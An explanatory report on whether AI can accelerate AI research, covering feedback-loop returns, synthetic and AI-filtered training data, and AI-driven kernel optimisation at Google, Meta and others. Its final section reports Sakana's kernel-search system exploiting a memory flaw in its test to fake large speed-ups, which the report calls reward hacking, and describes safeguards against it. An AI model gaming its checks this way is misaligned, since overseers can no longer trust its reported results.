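Returns above 1 are enough for gains to compound only if AI has taken over all of the research, so that the research workforce grows in step with efficiency. Writers on the intelligence explosion often leave out this condition. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if it held, returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill show that if research still needs experiments, the supply of chips is fixed and compute has a weight of two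 thirds, the effective returns are a third as large, which puts all their estimates below 1. A narrow tool is even further from the threshold because it adds to only part of the workforce's output.

### Why a narrow tool may give only a spurt

A loop that exceeds the threshold today may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, and describe two ways this could produce a temporary growth spurt.

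Some parts have little room for improvement. The kernel at 50 per cent efficiency, for example, can at most double in speed. Algorithms as a whole may have far more room. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could still grow by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or at least a factor of a million, after AI has fully automated AI research.

A part that can be improved without limit can also stop mattering. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute that process uses reduces the total from 100 to 75 units.

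| Times AI has halved the cost of one process | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency from the latest halving | Improved process's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 75 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 11% | 11% |
| No limit | 50 | – | 0% |

Amdahl's law applies here too, and it weakens the feedback loop. A small improvement in one process raises overall efficiency in proportion to that process's share of the total cost. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2 when that process accounts for half the cost. Halving the process's cost reduces its share to one third and, if nothing else changes, the loop's strength to 0.8. Progress then slows unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

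AI probably helps most where it can check results quickly. An agent can find out within minutes whether a program still gives the right output and runs faster, whereas testing a new network design may take a long series of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect larger gains in making models cheaper to run than in designing them. They add that the acceleration might be confined to narrow capabilities that have little use outside AI research.

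There is some evidence that agents exhaust the easy gains quickly. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers have long competed to train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly, and each 1 per cent of extra speed cost an estimated $2,500. The agents' curve comes from a single run and the human cost from interviews with contributors, so the level of spending at which agents plateau is less certain than the plateau itself.

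### Improvements that need larger training runs

In the calibration, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency counts as equivalent to a doubling of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper tries to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

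They began by retraining a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with individual innovations removed. Most innovations individually saved less than half of the compute. Together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, the older standard design, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

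Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and changes whose benefit does not depend on scale add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

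The extrapolation to frontier scale starts from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error at that scale. An earlier version of the paper, which Tadepalli quotes, put the total at 6,930. The experiments also leave out data selection, reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. The finding that small models gained far less is better supported, because Gundlach and colleagues measured much of it directly.

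If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what economists count as algorithmic progress is really growth in compute. They illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, with no new ideas. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs still rises by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

This result means that better algorithms may keep the feedback loop going only while training compute keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further improvements in algorithms don't raise capability until the laboratory has more chips, so the loop stops. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that an idea which works only at scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful,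 in a small trial. An AI tool that uses small runs to search for improvements would tend to miss such ideas, and those it did find might be the kind that made up only 12 per cent of past gains.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another interpretation, that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Historical data cannot settle this because frontier compute grew throughout the period.

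### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

The models described so far combine everything AI adds to research into one number, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, so it rises when an agent can take over another task, such as debugging training runs. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of inference compute does on those tasks, so it rises when a better kernel lets agents run on less compute.

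Acceleration requires AI both to do more research tasks and to become cheaper to run, because the tasks depend on one another. If AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, given Tadepalli's central elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, because humans would still have to do the other half. If AI could do more and more tasks but became no cheaper to run, the same chips would have to cover more work, and compute that does the work of 1,000 researchers could never add more than 1,000 researchers' worth of output.

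Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Tadepalli then estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45. The 60 per cent figure depends on only 15 tasks of more than four hours, but with Tadepalli's lowest value for it and the other inputs unchanged, the return would still be about 1.4.

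The efficiency return is only 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are weak and the model omits experimental compute. The result is consistent with the finding that today's loop is too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current strength of the feedback, whereas Tadepalli asks where progress would eventually lead if automation continued at its recent rate.

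Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency growth mattered more than all the other inputs combined. Half the weight in the growth estimate comes from the falling price of running open models, measured over about a year and a half. The efficiency return is this growth estimate divided by the growth of laboratory staff alone. Dividing instead by the faster growth of staff and experimental compute together, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, lowers the return from 1.07 to 0.80.

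## Training experiments with AI-labelled, AI-filtered and synthetic data

Part of the growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from better training data. AI tools that grade, select and rewrite this data are easier to evaluate than coding assistants, because researchers can train models on different data and compare their scores.

### From a test score to a compute-equivalent gain

For a fair comparison, the models must have the same network design, training settings and number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Score differences on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers often convert them into equivalent amounts of compute.

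Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe the conversion in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A researcher trains one model by the ordinary method with compute C and another with the same compute plus the improvement. The researcher then estimates the compute C′ that the ordinary method would need to match the second model's higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

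In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, which sells data curation, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. When part of the text was synthetic, the same model needed only 23.2 billion tokens to reach the same average score. Each token takes the same compute in both runs, so the second run reached that score with about 7.7 times less compute.

These figures depend heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human examples and preferences, gained more than 3,900-fold at following instructions but nothing on many other language benchmarks.

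Researchers still have to run the experiments because intuition about data is unreliable. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) removed pages from an old web crawl if near-copies appeared in other crawls. A model trained on the 10 per cent they kept performed worse than one trained on the 90 per cent they removed. The kept pages contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

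### Labelling examples

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), an early test of AI labelling, compared ChatGPT with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Both sorted tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price.

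ChatGPT's accuracy in judging whether a text was relevant ranged from 59 to 83 per cent across the four datasets, measured against trained research assistants' labels on texts where two of them agreed. At its least random setting, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 97 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for two research assistants, though two runs can agree because they make the same mistake.

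*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias. The difference matters when a laboratory pays for several labels per example. If five people are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. A model that is also right 70 per cent of the time but repeats its errors stays at 70 per cent however often it labels the same text.

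A laboratory therefore needs some trusted human labels to detect the model's bias. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with mathematical guarantees for recovering human preferences.

### Ranking answers

When a model learns from ratings after pretraining, the rater usually chooses the better of two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI system could make the choices instead of people.

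The labelling model, Google's PaLM 2, read the request and both answers, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability that each answer was better. The order of the answers tended to bias PaLM 2's judgement, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

Human judges then preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. In a separate test of harmlessness, judges rated 88 per cent of responses harmless after training on AI feedback and 76 per cent after training on human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

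When the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained, people still preferred the trained model's summaries 68 per cent of the time, so most of the gain did not require a larger labelling model. Adding AI labels to human labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

These results measure whether people liked the summaries and conversations, which is different from whether the answers were correct. The 2025 review cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, and proposed combining it with human feedback. Even so, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers now also use AI judges to evaluate models and to score answers against written criteria where no exact check exists.

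AI laboratories still pay people for training data, even though AI-generated labels are cheap. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, estimated in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. Laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write difficult questions and show how they would answer them. Human work has shifted from routine labelling towards the cases where models are least reliable.

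### Filtering the web

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational pages, using a filter trained on a large model's grades. Their work shows the resources this kind of filter requires and the gains from using it.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, graded 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. It added up points for separate criteria and was prompted to look for school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. At a minute a page, one person working full-time would have needed about four years to grade this sample.

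Penedo and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the grades, using 410,000 of the graded pages, and tested it on the remaining 50,000. The classifier used an existing model to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and estimated the grade from those numbers. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages, was 82 per cent.

The classifier then graded all of FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text. Penedo and colleagues kept pages with a grade of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. The grading took 6,000 chip-hours on H100s. Having Llama grade every page would have taken about 1.5 million chip-hours, assuming two operations per parameter for each token and 400 trillion operations a second per chip.

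FineWeb-Edu's developers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of the filtered and unfiltered datasets. Filtering raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score rose from 33 to 37 per cent. Guessing gets 25 per cent on MMLU, so the model's lead over chance grew by half. FineWeb-Edu reached an MMLU score of 33.6 per cent after 38 billion tokens, whereas Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion. FineWeb-Edu therefore needed about an eighth of the training compute, but only on a test that closely matches what the filter selects.

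### Rewriting the web

Filtering only selects existing pages. A model can also rephrase a page into new text, such as an encyclopedia entry or a set of questions and answers. A small model can do this because the original page supplies the facts. A model can instead write new textbooks from a list of topics, but this relies more on what the model has already learned.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare rephrased web text with generated textbooks. They measured validation loss, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Rephrased text on its own was no better than ordinary web text, and generated textbooks on their own were worse. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as web text alone.

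*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used 12 benchmarks to compare styles of rewriting pretraining text. Text rewritten in any of four formats (tables, mathematics problems, tutorials, and lists of questions and answers) beat DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset in the comparison. The researchers used these four formats to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens.

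| Study | Compared with | Synthetic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered web text | 33% | Same validation loss 5 to 10 times as fast |
| DatologyAI | Lightly curated web text | 40% | Same benchmark average 7.7 times as fast |
| DatologyAI | Nvidia's synthetic data, also mixed with web text | 40% | Same benchmark average 2.7 times as fast |
| Niklaus and colleagues | DCLM, filtered web text | 50% | Average score of 17.2 instead of 13.8 |

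If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 7.7-fold gain equals nearly two years of progress and a 2.7-fold gain about eleven months. The 2.7-fold figure is a better guide to what a laboratory with good data could gain. DatologyAI rewrote pages from a selected, high-quality source, so its 7.7-fold gain includes the benefit of filtering as well as rewriting. These gains cannot be added to the yearly tripling, because estimates of that growth already include some of the benefit of better data.

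Studies disagree on the best share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that about 30 per cent was best for rephrased text, judged by validation loss, while benchmark scores in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments peaked at between 60 and 80 per cent. The different measures probably explain part of the gap. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts many kinds of natural text, whereas benchmarks test how well it answers questions, and many of the rewritten pages resemble those questions. The exact share may not matter much, since Kang and colleagues found similar results with 33 and 67 per cent rephrased text, though larger models did slightly better with the lower share.

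Synthetic text also has drawbacks that an average score doesn't show. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, rewriting pages as tables improved reading comprehension but lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. Mixing in ordinary web text recovered much of the loss. They warn that data can seem better in general when its format just happens to match the benchmarks.

Larger rewriting models brought little benefit. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better training text than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one. Niklaus and colleagues saw no consistent gain above 1 billion parameters for most prompts, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. This suggests that rephrasing does more than copy a stronger model's knowledge into a weaker one, so frontier laboratories could benefit too. But none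 of these experiments trained a model anywhere near frontier size.

The variety of the synthetic text mattered more than how closely it followed the prompt. When prompted for mathematics problems, Qwen 3 included a problem and a solution every time, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68 per cent of a smaller sample, but its text was more varied, and models trained on it scored higher.

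The reported speed-ups leave out the compute needed to generate the synthetic text. Training takes about 6,000 H100-hours on ordinary web text and about 770 in the shorter run with DatologyAI's text, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token and the same chip speed as before. If DatologyAI generated text at the same rate as FinePhrase, about 33 million tokens per H100-hour, the run's 9.3 billion synthetic tokens would take another 280 H100-hours. Including that time would reduce the speed-up from 7.7 times to 5.7 times.

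Generating the text alone would take about 8,400 hours with the 70-billion-parameter model used to generate REWIRE, an earlier dataset. That is more than the training run the text was meant to shorten. Reusing the text spreads those hours over many runs, so the rewriting model's lower compute use matters most to a laboratory that needs new text for each run.

### Problems and environments with checkable results

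In programming and mathematics, models can write new problems whose answers a program can check. Davidson and colleagues describe experiments in which a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the researchers trained the model further on those that worked. The extra training used about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute. Running the solutions catches many errors that another language model might miss, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

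Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of check. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This makes the supply of suitable problems important. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) introduces SynthLLM, a method that turns pretraining documents into training data for mathematical reasoning.

AI agents practise in environments such as a terminal, a file system or a copy of a shopping website, with tasks to complete and a way to score the outcome. AI can help write the software and the tasks, but Millidge describes environments that programmers build largely by hand, along with many recordings of people using them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes these environments in the billions of dollars of data-related spending by OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Millidge nor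 Epoch AI measures how much an additional environment improves capability, so the evidence for generated environments is much weaker than for rephrased text.

### Model collapse and inherited errors

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, rare material may gradually disappear. Suppose one page in a million contains a certain fact, and a model reproduces it at that rate. A sample of a million generated pages has a 37 per cent chance of leaving the fact out. If it is left out, a successor trained only on that sample cannot learn it, and neither can later models trained only on the successor's output. Researchers call this loss of quality and variety *model collapse*.

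Kang and colleagues trace the concept to a 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues about repeatedly training models on generated text. They also cite 2024 work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found damage after a single round of training, in one case with as little as 1 per cent synthetic data. That experiment used a small model trained on children's stories.

Researchers usually reply that laboratories mix generated text with real text, which restores the rare material in each round. Rephrasing also gives some protection because each output starts from a different real page. The larger experiments partly support this. Niklaus and colleagues found that mixed data beat purely synthetic data in all four formats, by 0.1 points for mathematics problems and 2 points for tutorials. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but their results with generated textbooks were closer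 to what collapse would predict. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and one with two thirds stayed behind.

Both studies give good evidence that synthetic text does not always harm a model, but they tested only one round of training and cannot show what happens after five or ten. As language models write more of the web's new pages, it also becomes harder to ensure that the text mixed in with synthetic data is human-written.

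A classifier's errors can spread to the models trained on its data even without model collapse. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept far more pages about education and history and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on the filtered data was worse at predicting text from Reddit and Twitter, but better at predicting academic writing and computer code. The classifier's 82 per cent F1 score could not reveal this bias because it measured agreement with Llama's grades. A careless human grader affects only some of the pages, but a classifier's bias affects every page it screens and every model trained on the pages it keeps.

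### How long better filtering can continue

Filtering becomes less useful as training runs grow. FineWeb-Edu kept about 9 per cent of its source, so training a model on 15 trillion tokens would take more than eleven passes through the dataset. Repetition lowered the score even in a small test by DatologyAI, where a model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens scored 45.5 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for one trained on 20 billion different tokens.

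Synthetic text can extend a limited supply of web text. In the same test, having a model continue half of each document brought the score back to 46.2 per cent, and DatologyAI's own method reached 50.4 per cent. The company treats this as evidence that synthetic data can overcome a shortage of web text. But the model that wrote the continuations had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge from outside the test. A frontier laboratory that has already used most of the web would have less outside knowledge to add.

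Researchers can therefore gain from filtering more than once, by improving the filter and applying it to new pages, but each improvement works on what earlier filters have left. Rewriting the pages that a filter would discard may offer more room for improvement. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

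### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress in recent years is progress in data. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which was aimed more closely at the abilities people test. He admits that his case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

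*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a nearly identical experiment. It combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The compute-equivalent gain was 12x from better data and 3.7x from better model recipes.

The gains from the new data and the new model recipe overlap. Multiplied together they would give a factor of 44, but the joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year amounts to only about 15-fold over six years. The recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 if the data are changed first, while the data still add a factor of about 4 if the recipe is changed first. On a logarithmic scale, data thus account for between half and nine tenths of the combined gain, depending on the order.

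This supports Millidge's view for small models, but not yet for frontier ones. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-3's training run in 2020. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while larger ones can tolerate more of it and need more tokens than a strict filter leaves. Many improvements in model design are also meant to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that small experiments cannot show. Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains from model design grow with scale, which is another reason not to extend the result to frontier models.

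Epoch AI's essay concludes that better data and methods that work only at scale both matter, but that probably neither fully explains the measured pace of progress. Progress is still very rapid in some estimates meant to exclude models that learned from synthetic data or from stronger models. But capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that work only at scale.

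Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts expert data and learning from other models in a separate category from efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge to support the view that a lack of good data could hold AI back. They also cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further, in which case a shortage would be less of a threat.

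Even if Millidge is right, AI tools are responsible for only part of the gain. The datasets in the 2019–2025 experiment also improved through larger web crawls, better text extraction and hand-written rules, and the experiment did not cover synthetic data or expert demonstrations. The results do suggest that data work is a promising target for automation. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the article cites, notes that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing them. Those tests would still need compute. Kang and colleagues used more than 100,000 GPU-hours to compare three kinds of synthetic text in models of at most 3 billion parameters.

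## Case reports of AI saving computing power

Experiments on training data use a great deal of compute, so laboratories benefit from getting more computation out of each chip-hour. Several companies now use AI systems to rewrite the programs that run on their chips. Most of the evidence on how much compute this saves comes from the companies' own accounts of individual successes.

### Automated program search

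The usual method is to search through many versions of a program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a test that runs any version and scores it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with some other programs and their scores.
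2. A language model proposes an edit, giving the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
3. The test runs the edited program, checks its output and measures its speed.
4. The best programs go into the database and supply the starting points for later rounds.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to calculations on encrypted data, reports that only programs that rank highly and give correct output return to the database. AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety, because a search that kept only the fastest program could get stuck on variations of one idea. A small, fast Gemini model proposes most of the edits and a larger one occasionally adds a better idea. Each candidate has to pass easy tests before it reaches the more demanding ones.

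Novikov and colleagues checked whether the repeated rounds matter by giving the model the same starting program every time. The results were worse on both mathematical problems they tried. Using only a small model also gave worse results on one of the problems, so the method should improve as language models do.

This kind of search can succeed with an unreliable model because automatic tests can check its proposals quickly. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is an improvement. An engineer who needed ten minutes to judge each proposal would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to judge them all. If an automatic test takes one minute, 100 chips can test all thousand in ten minutes.

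Few research tasks are as easy to check as those where AlphaEvolve saved computing power. Novikov and colleagues say that it cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments. It can use about 100 compute-hours per candidate, which would be enough for a small training run but far too little for a frontier-scale one.

The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. But those problems test the search itself, and a good score on them does not save computing power.

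### Why a 23 per cent gain became 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve's best-documented saving in AI training involves a kernel that multiplies large matrices by splitting the work into smaller blocks, called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It used half of the matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users, and the researchers kept the other half to test whether the new rule also worked on shapes not used in the search.

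The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The overall saving was smaller because the kernel took up only part of the training time, a limit described by Amdahl's law. At 1.23 times its old speed, the kernel needs 18.7 per cent less time, so it must have taken about 5.3 per cent of the original run to save 1 per cent overall. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only that 5.3 per cent. Because the 1 per cent figure is rounded, the kernel's true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent.

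AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention by 32 per cent in a model that Google runs on GPUs. FlashAttention is a kernel for the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. AlphaEvolve made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs 15 per cent faster. Novikov and colleagues do not report how much computing time these changes saved across the whole model, and others cannot work it out without knowing the kernel's share of the running time.

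Saving even 1 per cent of the computing time on a large training run is worthwhile. If GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 chips for 90 days, the lower of Epoch AI's assumptions, it took 86.4 million chip-hours, and a 1 per cent saving would be 864,000. A search that tried 1,000 candidate kernels at 100 chip-hours each would use 100,000. Timing a kernel usually takes far less than 100 chip-hours, so the search would probably save more computing time than it used within one run.

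### Scheduling a data centre

Google's other measured saving came from Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half of its processor is idle, and that idle capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing the machine. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's penalty is

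c + m + m/c + c/m

Borg prefers the machine with the lowest penalty. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so Borg tends to choose machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly. The penalty is 2.4 if the job would take 20 per cent of each resource, and 5.25 if it would take 20 per cent of the processor and 80 per cent of the memory.

The engineers developed the formula in a simulator with past workloads, tested it on recent workloads not used in the search, and then introduced it everywhere. Based on measurements after the rollout, it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the formula had by then been in use for more than a year.

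This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because Google measured the effect across its whole fleet. But the fleet also runs Google's other products, and the formula deals with ordinary processors and memory, so much of the recovered capacity may be of little use for training AI models.

### Results from 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the AlphaEvolve system's first year, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a small and fast memory. Earlier work of this kind had taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database, the system reduced the extra data written to storage by 20 per cent. The review gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

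The largest gains in AI training came from companies other than Google. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, trained and ran its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. Specialists at Google have tuned its main kernels for years, while Klarna and Schrödinger may have started from less efficient code. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier laboratory could still gain.

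### AI-written kernels at Meta

Meta needs many kernels because its advertising systems run more than 1,500 models on chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own MTIA chips, and a kernel tuned for one chip may run badly on another. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta's engineers, reports that tuning for each platform takes an expert two to eight weeks.

KernelEvolve, the system the paper describes, scores each candidate program by its speed relative to a standard version written in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. A score of 2 means twice as fast, and a program that crashes or gives wrong answers scores zero. In the paper's examples, the first ten attempts are independent of one another, but later attempts can draw on error messages and measurements of what slowed down earlier versions. The models' training data doesn't cover Meta's own chips, so the system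 looks up the chips' manuals and adds the relevant parts to the prompt.

The paper reports gains of 1.25 to 17 times on selected kernels, but the gain depends on the baseline and the input size. For one operation on sequences of user events, the new kernel ran 2.3 times as fast as the direct PyTorch version at one input size, but only 1.62 times as fast as a workaround that engineers commonly used. On much larger inputs, it took about twice as long as the workaround. A company can avoid such slowdowns by choosing the faster version for each input size, but averaging only over favourable sizes would exaggerate the benefit.

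Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a later post on the company's engineering blog, gives figures for whole models in production. One advertising model on Nvidia chips handled over 60 per cent more requests with the same hardware, and another trained over 25 per cent faster on MTIA chips. The Nvidia model already used optimised vendor libraries, so a slow starting point doesn't fully explain the gain. Each figure comes from a single model, and Meta does not give an average across its other models.

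The next table converts the main results into the chip time saved on the same work.

| Case | Reported gain | Less chip time for the same work | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster | 19% | Novikov and colleagues |
| Gemini's whole training run | 1% less time | 1% | Novikov and colleagues |
| Meta advertising model, training on MTIA | Over 25% more throughput | Over 20% | Meta |
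| Meta advertising model, serving on Nvidia | Over 60% more throughput | Over 37% | Meta |
| Klarna transformer, training | Twice as fast | 50% | Google DeepMind |

AI can also save computing power by writing kernels for operations that lack them. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare their input data. If one of these has no kernel for a new chip, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. In one production model, the slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with this arrangement, compared with 61 when the preparation happened before the request was sent. Writing an adequate kernel for an operation that has none may therefore be worth more than improving a well-tuned kernel by a few per cent.

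### Sakana's faulty speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Outsiders could not reproduce the gains. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's repost of a news report, *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*.

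The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a user examined the kernels and found that a flaw in how the test handled memory had let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana acknowledged this in a statement. Such a flaw can arise, for example, when the test runs the original program first and leaves its answer in memory. A new program that returns the leftover answer without calculating anything would then look both correct and extremely fast.

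NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training. A program search is prone to the same problem because it keeps whatever scores well, and testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will exploit a flaw in the test. The size of the claimed speedups was a warning sign. A chip's peak speed limits how fast a kernel can run, so a hundredfold speedup implies either a very slow starting point or a faulty test.

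Later systems use several safeguards. Wafer, a start-up, runs a kernel more than once on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ by even one bit. This catches kernels that read from neighbouring parts of memory, whose contents change between runs. Wafer also clears cached memory between timings. At Meta, ordinary software writes the test code and the language model writes only the kernel, so the model does not control how the test scores its work.

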